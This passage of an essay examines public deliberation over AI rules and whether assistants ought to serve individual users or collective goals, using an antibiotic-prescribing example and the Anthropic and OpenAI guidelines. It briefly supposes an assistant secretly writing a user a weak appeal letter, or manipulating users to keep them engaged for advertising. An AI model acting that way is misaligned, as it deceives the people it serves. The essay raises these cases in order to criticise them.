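*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the project, considers how to include many more people. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could check the statement at every stage, which would be difficult if a model summarised a thousand opinions at once. But an unusual view held by a tenth of the residents could disappear in the first round if those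 residents were spread evenly, one to a table.

Participants also never meet. This may help them be frank, but the essay acknowledges that they have little chance to build trust or empathy. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes a similar criticism, arguing that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Those relationships probably matter more to neighbours who must live with a decision than to strangers choosing rules for a chatbot.

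### What people want a say in

*Making good* (O’Keeffe, 2025) reports on workshops held by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton discussed what "public good" means and whether AI could contribute to it. These questions are broader than how a chatbot should answer. Local community researchers helped design and run the workshops, and brought in people whom AI research often misses.

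Participants wanted AI to make life fairer, protect the most vulnerable and leave people more time for each other. They were keen on using it to diagnose cancer or study the climate, but treated serious environmental damage as unacceptable. They also had views on where organisations should use AI. A group in Southampton would allow a care home to use it to order supplies and plan menus, provided it gave staff more time with residents. The Brixton group decided unanimously that AI should not diagnose mental health problems.

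In Belfast, participants played decision-makers considering facial recognition for the police. They concluded that they couldn't introduce the cameras yet, mainly because they distrusted the existing oversight of the police. In a national survey, 88 per cent of people in Northern Ireland had seen such technology as broadly beneficial. A few people in one city can't refute a survey, but they had the harder task of deciding whether to use the technology, which depends on trust in the people who would run it as well as on its benefits.

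Many participants doubted that companies would put the public good before profit. They wanted companies, public institutions and communities to share power over decisions to deploy AI. The institute's researchers drafted a list of expectations from the workshops and finalised it after participants had commented, a check that OpenAI's study lacked.

*Citizens' assemblies* are an established way to discuss such questions. Organisers randomly select a small group to resemble the population, and its members typically hear from experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. The Brussels region planned one for autumn 2026, for about 65 residents to discuss how to make digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible. According to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026), experts on AI and public participation would advise the residents,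 whose recommendations would go to the regional government.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that the Ada Lovelace Institute supports, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become a central part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN process, and in September it was still designing the community assemblies.

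### Who took part, and who chose the questions

The table applies three tests to the trials and to the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops.

| Project | Did participants resemble the people affected? | Did they set the agenda? | Did the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Partly: US adults who had heard of generative AI | Largely, but only on rules for a chatbot | No |
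| OpenAI's grants | It varied, and teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access | Partly: OpenAI suggested questions, but teams could write their own | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Partly: English readers in 19 countries | No, they judged answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected | No |
| Habermas Machine | One sample represented the UK population | No, the researchers chose the questions | No |
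| Ada Lovelace workshops | Diverse, but only 47 people | Largely | No |

A representative sample of the population can contain very few of the people whom a rule affects most. Suppose a developer wants rules for a chatbot that advises benefit claimants, and 2 per cent of adults are claiming. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would include about 20 claimants, and the other 980 could outvote them. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that questions about minority groups might need extra participants from those groups.

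OpenAI limited its grants to questions about model behaviour partly because it could test the answers by comparing different versions of a model. It acknowledged that democratic processes could also address AI's economic impact and who should share in its benefits. These topics are much closer to what people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton wanted to discuss. A company could follow all of the public's advice on a chatbot's tone and still keep full control over where it sells the chatbot and what it does with the profits.

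A narrow agenda has an advantage, which is that it can expose disagreements that general principles can hide. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but they may disagree about whether a particular joke is. OpenAI found such disagreements by asking people to rank actual answers. Huang and colleagues also recommend showing participants examples of a model's behaviour. A future trial could let people propose the topics first and then judge examples of each.

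### Why developers keep the final say

OpenAI gave several reasons for not automatically adopting participants' preferences. Participants had ranked answers to particular prompts and may not have considered the wider effects on society. For example, someone might reasonably like a political message that a chatbot has tailored to them, without thinking about the effect of a campaign using it to write millions of such messages. This is another case in which serving each user could harm the group. OpenAI's reviewers also considered safety policy and whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends.

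Some proposals cannot be carried out through training alone. The moderators of the 2023 trial removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. There is also a democratic argument against binding a company to the result, since nobody elected the 1,002 participants to make rules for everyone else. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that these participants expressed the will of the American public.

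These are good reasons for a company to refuse particular proposals, but not for it to be the only judge of its own refusals. OpenAI began its 2025 account by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. If participants overlook the wider effects of a rule, organisers can explain those effects and give people time to discuss them. Ireland's citizens' assemblies hear from experts for this purpose.

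A company could also promise in advance either to adopt any proposal with enough support or to publish its reasons for refusing. If it cited safety, an outside body could judge whether that reason was justified. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues question whether Anthropic's document should be called a constitution and recommend that it cite human rights law, which would provide another external standard.

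*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They wrote after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress in September 2026 and promised outside evaluators access to their systems. Landemore and Tang object that the companies would bring in these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so rivals would have little reason to believe the results.

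They compare the AI race to a *stag hunt*, a situation in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each stops cooperating if they expect the others to stop. On this view, companies and governments have less need of a world authority to force them to cooperate than of a witness they all trust. An assembly would then be useful even without legal power. But this depends on whether they are right about the incentives, because a trusted witness won't stop a company that would rather race ahead even when it is sure its rivals will slow down.

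*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and others in the US helped redesign the algorithm that allocates kidneys for transplant. The earlier system gave weight to how many years of life a patient stood to gain, and people objected that this was unfair to older patients. The new one weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years. AI companies replace their models far more often, so the public would need either a much faster process or a say over principles that carry over from one model to the next.

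## Arguments for and against organising AI around collective goals

Developers can use a vote to learn which rules people want for an AI model, but the result doesn't settle whether the model should put a shared aim ahead of the person using it. Philosophers and economists were debating the choice between individual and collective goals long before chatbots existed. Their arguments apply differently to the three senses of a collective goal: the sum of people's interests, an aim they hold jointly, and a common good.

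Antibiotic prescribing is a good test case for whether AI should serve individual or collective goals. Suppose a teacher who has had bronchitis for six days is due to sing at her sister's wedding on Saturday. She asks an online clinic's AI assistant, which can issue prescriptions, for an antibiotic. The drug would probably shorten her cough by about half a day. It would also make resistant bacteria slightly more likely to spread, which makes antibiotics less useful for other people.

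Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 such patients ask the assistant each year. If it agrees every time, they have 50,000 fewer days of coughing between them, but 2,000 other people catch resistant infections and are each ill for 40 days longer, a total of 80,000 days. The teacher's share of this harm is less than a day, spread over strangers, so a doctor with one patient might ignore it. The assistant's developer can't, because the assistant will handle all 100,000 requests in much the same way.

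### People formed by their communities

In *Human-centric AI*, Taylor, O'Dell and Murphy (2023) contrast Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I am because we are", the best-known maxim of the southern African philosophy Ubuntu. In Ubuntu, they write, people's lives are so entangled that one person's behaviour can affect everyone in the community. The researcher Sabelo Mhlambi applied this idea to AI in 2020. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that Mhlambi wants to define personhood by relations with others instead of rationality. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi concludes that the harms of automated decisions violate this relational personhood.

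On this view, an assistant misunderstands the teacher if it sees her only as someone who wants a pill. She wants it so that she can sing for her sister. Her elderly relatives at the wedding are among the people resistant bacteria could harm, and their health is part of what is good for her.

The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that Ubuntu, which writers on AI sometimes use as little more than a slogan, adds something substantial on privacy. The usual model treats data as something a person controls and can agree to share. But if the teacher tells the assistant that her mother and aunt had breast cancer, she also reveals something about her sister's risk, which her sister hasn't agreed to share.

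Taylor and colleagues' main example is a US health algorithm that used spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. Black Americans had less access to healthcare and less trust in it, so less was spent on their care, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Taylor and colleagues think an Ubuntu approach would have involved people who understood this. Perhaps it would, but a developer who cared only about individuals would have had the same reason to fix the algorithm, since each patient whose needs it underestimated had grounds to complain.

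The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that communities form people to a claim about what people owe them. A village may have made a woman who she is and still be wrong to forbid her to leave. Boston University's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* describes Ubuntu as putting the good of the community before individual self-interest, which, taken literally, would give her little protection. Other accounts of African ethics would protect her better. Kwame Gyekye defended a moderate communitarianism that includes individual rights, and Thaddeus Metz bases human dignity on people's capacity for community with others.

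Ubuntu mainly supports joint aims and common goods. It offers little reason to add up individuals' welfare, because the total can be the same whether or not people have anything to do with each other. It also favours a slow way of agreeing on joint aims. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi accepts that seeking fairness and consensus will often slow AI development, and adds "that's fine". Companies may disagree, and *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (Segun, 2024) argues that their basic motives for adopting AI may conflict with both communal relationships and human dignity.

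### Goods that nobody can have alone

The teacher can own a packet of antibiotics, but she can't make sure by herself that antibiotics keep working. The common-good tradition, which runs from Aristotle through Thomas Aquinas to modern Catholic teaching, is about goods that no one can secure alone. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council defined the common good as the conditions of social life that let groups and individuals reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on protecting the human person in the age of AI, belongs to the same tradition.

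The argument for collective goals is that a million assistants can each serve their users well while the conditions those users share get worse, so someone has to look after those conditions directly. For example, navigation apps can each serve their drivers well while traffic on a city's roads gets worse. The Commission's White Paper praised looking after shared conditions in general terms but didn't require it.

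Liberals object that people disagree about what a good society is, so "the common good" can mean whatever the people in charge prefer. A ministry could call social harmony a common good and have AI assistants discourage complaints. Defenders can reply by limiting the idea to things people need whatever else they want, such as effective medicines, clean water and honest courts. But they still have to decide who bears the burden of protecting these things. For example, withholding antibiotics to keep them effective may leave some patients coughing for half a day longer, which is harder for a cleaner who loses wages than for a teacher with sick pay.

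Catholic teaching pairs the common good with *subsidiarity*, the principle that larger bodies shouldn't take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave examples of local management in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They did this without a national plan. Antibiotic use needs agreement on a much larger scale, because resistant bacteria spread far beyond the place where they emerge.

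### Separate people

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total welfare, doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone can sensibly endure a painful operation for a healthier old age, because the same person benefits. But if a society harms one person to help another, the first person gets nothing in return. Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that there is no social being who experiences both the loss and the gain, only individuals with their own lives, and that nobody may violate their rights even to do more good overall.

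Suppose a man with severe pneumonia will die without a last-resort antibiotic, but keeping the drug back would save slightly more years of life among future patients. An assistant that maximises total welfare would let him die, which is a powerful objection to such an assistant.

However, the objection doesn't always favour the user, because the people who catch resistant infections are separate persons too. Suppose that prescribing to the 100,000 patients with coughs caused only 1,000 resistant infections. The patients would gain 50,000 days and other people would lose 40,000, so prescribing would produce a net gain of 10,000 days. But 1,000 people would each be ill for 40 more days so that others could cough for half a day less. If gains to some people can't make up for losses to others, slightly shorter coughs can't make up for 40 days of serious illness.

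Nozick's theory of rights applies less well to this case. Each prescription creates only a tiny risk for any other person, and Nozick admitted that risk is a difficult problem for theories like his. A ban on everything that might slightly endanger someone would also ban driving.

The objection applies much less to common goods when the people who give something up also benefit. The teacher, for example, may need an effective antibiotic herself in ten years. The objection is also weak against a joint aim if everyone who gives something up for it actually agreed to it.

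### Knowledge that no planner holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner would need to know the particular circumstances of millions of people, and that this knowledge exists only in scattered pieces. In his example, if a source of tin runs out or someone finds a new use for it, the price rises and manufacturers use less without needing to know why.

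A health ministry doesn't know that one of the clinic's patients has had weak lungs since childhood, or that another is leaving on Sunday for a month in a place without a doctor. The patients can tell the assistant these things, but the information comes too late to help them if the ministry has already worked out the best treatment for everyone from averages.

Hayek's argument is arguably weaker now than in 1945, because a company whose assistant talks to millions of people knows far more about them than any planner could then. But it still has force. He thought that much of the relevant knowledge could not be put into statistics, and people often discover what they want only when they face a real choice. Collecting all this information would also give the company a great deal of power.

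A better reply is that prices leave out externalities. The price of an antibiotic usually doesn't include the harm from resistance, so people who go by the price will use too much. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices miss some harms, such as factory smoke, and that societies need another way to deal with them. His argument is therefore stronger against a system that tries to calculate the best total for everyone than against aims shared by people who know their own circumstances, or general rules that protect a common good.

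### Who defines the goal

Whoever defines a collective goal gains power over everyone else. An insurer that owned the clinic and wanted to save money could tell the assistant to refuse antibiotics "to protect the community". Even an honest official would have some of this power, because someone has to choose between imperfect ways of combining people's views, as Arrow's theorem implies.

Anthropic argues in Claude's constitution that AI could make such power more dangerous. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, so enough refusals could stop them. If AI systems do the work instead, that check disappears. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such people need, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether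 people gained it through a fair process and use it openly, and whether institutions such as courts and elections can check it.

Patients could similarly ask whether the insurer publishes its rule and whether it refuses cheap antibiotics as often as expensive ones. If it does both, it is probably concerned about resistance, but if it refuses only the expensive ones, it is probably concerned about money.

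The worry about power applies to all three senses of a collective goal. The insurer could choose which effects to include in a sum, announce a joint aim that nobody agreed to, or call its own savings a common good. A false claim about a joint aim is perhaps the easiest of these to expose, because the supposed members can say they never agreed.

However, giving up collective goals wouldn't remove this power. A company that promises to serve each user still decides what serving them means, and it could train its assistant to keep them talking in order to sell adverts. *Human-centricity in AI governance* warns that if people ignore AI's wider effects on society, AI services may mainly serve the interests of their owners and designers. Collective goals still need stronger checks, because nobody can opt out of a goal that binds everyone, whereas users can leave a bad service if they have an alternative.

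### Loyalty to the user

People tell doctors and lawyers things they would tell almost nobody else, partly because these professionals are supposed to be on their side. An AI assistant may learn even more about them. If a man asked for help appealing against a parking fine, an assistant that was also designed to protect the city's finances might write him a slightly weak letter without his ever knowing. An assistant that weighed the interests of a million people equally would give his interests one millionth of the total weight.

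But professional loyalty has limits. Lawyers may not forge evidence for their clients. They can also argue for one side because the other side can have a lawyer too, and a judge hears both. When the teacher asks for an antibiotic, nobody represents the people who may later catch resistant infections, and those people don't yet know they will be affected.

So loyalty is a strong reason not to make an assistant maximise everyone's welfare or pursue a joint aim the user never accepted. But it is compatible with limits that protect a common good, provided the user knows about them. A doctor can openly refuse the teacher an antibiotic because it would barely help her and would add to resistance. Exaggerating the side effects to put her off would be disloyal, even if the result were the same.

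### Individual aims within shared limits

Several positions combine the two sides. The simplest lets people pursue their own aims within limits set by the group, much as drivers choose their destination but must obey speed limits. The assistant would work for the teacher but follow prescribing rules from a public health body. This answers much of Hayek's objection, because no central body has to plan each patient's treatment.

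Limiting individual actions may not prevent harm that comes from their number. One prescription does very little harm, so a rule against seriously harmful prescriptions would allow all 100,000. The health body could instead limit the total. In this example, every 100 prescriptions lead to two resistant infections. If the health body accepted 400 extra infections a year, the clinic could issue 20,000 prescriptions and would have to find the fifth of patients who would benefit most. But accepting 400 infections is a collective choice, so people still need a fair way to make it.

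The philosopher Iason Gabriel considered how to make such choices in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers don't have to find the true moral theory. They need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He discussed three ways to find them:

- look for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights
- ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own place in society
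- combine people's actual views through voting or other democratic methods.

Behind the veil, the teacher wouldn't know whether she would be one of the 100,000 people with a cough or one of the 2,000 with a resistant infection. If she had an equal chance of being any of them, prescribing to everyone would spare her an average of 0.49 days of coughing but add 0.78 days of illness, so she would want the clinic to restrict the drug. With only 1,000 infections, prescribing to everyone would be better for her on average, sparing her 0.50 days and adding 0.40. But Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst position, so they would still restrict the drug. The veil stops the teacher from favouring her own case, but she would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

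*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, rejects preferences as the main target for AI, whether one person's or everyone's combined. Preferences can be incomplete, can change, and don't capture everything people value. The paper argues that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these norms. For example, an AI tutor shouldn't simply do a pupil's homework on request, while an AI agent negotiating rent may openly take its client's side.

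This helps explain why a defence lawyer should be loyal to one side but a judge should not. But existing norms can be bad. Many doctors once prescribed antibiotics freely for coughs, and an assistant that copied them would have made antibiotic resistance worse. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single established role, since the same person may ask it about a rash, a love letter and a tax return. Someone has to decide which norms apply, and that person gains some of the power that critics of collective goals worry about.

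### How developers draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine service to users with limits that protect other people. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says Claude should give weight to the instructions of its *principals* and act on their behalf. The principals are Anthropic, the *operators* who build products with Claude, and users. Third parties can't direct Claude in this way, but it should give weight to their interests. If a doorbell camera used Claude, the householder could give Claude instructions, while a teenager across the road would depend on how much weight Claude gave his interests.

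When users' wishes conflict with the well-being of others, Anthropic wants Claude to do what is "most beneficial", like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. But following the codes and doing what is most beneficial can lead to different results. A contractor can build a rich client a third garage without breaking any code, while one who always did what was most beneficial might try to persuade the client to pay for a school instead.

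Most of the document fits the contractor better. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives. The document's strictest rules also limit what Claude does without giving it goals to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but this rule doesn't require it to prevent one.

For less extreme harms, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether Claude would cause it directly. It should also consider whether people could get the same help elsewhere and whether those at risk have consented. Anthropic recognises that small effects on opinions can add up, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

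OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation. The company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

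The other values extend to people besides the user. Minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attention to the people affected and to relevant social and professional norms. This attention to norms resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, though OpenAI treats norms as one consideration among several. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

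Both companies have also considered their own interests. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but not to favour it otherwise when deciding how to help people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, listed maintaining the company's "license to operate" among its aims. But OpenAI has also said it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them.

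The public can object to these choices only if it can understand them. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents an article in which the legal scholar argues that Anthropic had no good reason to assume people wouldn't be interested in the details. Shany thinks that if the company considered the constitution too difficult for the public, it should have written a more accessible version.

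### What the medical assistant should do

Two more patients make the positions easier to compare. Each ordinary course of antibiotics still causes an average of 0.8 days of illness among other people. A man with chronic lung disease would recover three days sooner with a course. The man with severe pneumonia needs the last-resort drug to survive, but withholding it would save slightly more years of life among future patients.

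| Position | Teacher with a cough | Man with lung disease | Man with severe pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only the user | Prescribe if she still wants it after hearing the facts | Prescribe | Prescribe |
| Maximise total welfare | Refuse | Prescribe | Refuse |
| Serve the user within medical norms | Refuse, but treat her symptoms | Prescribe | Prescribe |

The third position fits all three cases best. It preserves the drug when the patient would gain little, but doesn't deny it to a dying man for a slightly better total. But the result depends on the norms. Under a guideline that reserved last-resort drugs for younger patients, the man with pneumonia could die too.

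Under Anthropic's approach, the teacher can accept the risk of side effects for herself, but she can't consent to resistant infections on behalf of other people. One prescription does little harm and she could perhaps get the drug elsewhere, which favours helping her, but the assistant would issue the prescription itself, and the same policy would affect thousands of people. The clinic could settle this by telling the assistant to follow national prescribing guidelines, since Anthropic lets operators make reasonable decisions about their products. OpenAI's emphasis on professional norms would probably lead to the same result.

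If the assistant refuses, it should tell the teacher that the drug would help her only a little and that antibiotic resistance is part of the reason for refusing. It can suggest ways to relieve the cough, explain which symptoms would need urgent care, and offer her a conversation with a doctor. Some doctors also use delayed prescriptions, which patients collect only if they get worse or don't improve. Anthropic wants Claude to be open when it declines part of a task, so Claude shouldn't pretend, for example, that the clinic has run out of antibiotics.

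A general-purpose chatbot has a different role because it can't prescribe anything. If the teacher asks how well antibiotics work for bronchitis, it should answer accurately, even if she may use the answer to argue with her doctor. But if she asks it to invent symptoms that would get her a prescription, it should refuse, because inventing them would deceive the doctor and undermine the limit.

It is harder to refuse antibiotics to the cleaner without sick pay. She has the same cough as the teacher, but losing half a day's wages may leave her unable to pay her rent. A health body could make an exception for patients like her, though this would do some harm to people who later catch resistant infections. Sick pay would help her more without adding to resistance, but a medical assistant can't provide it.
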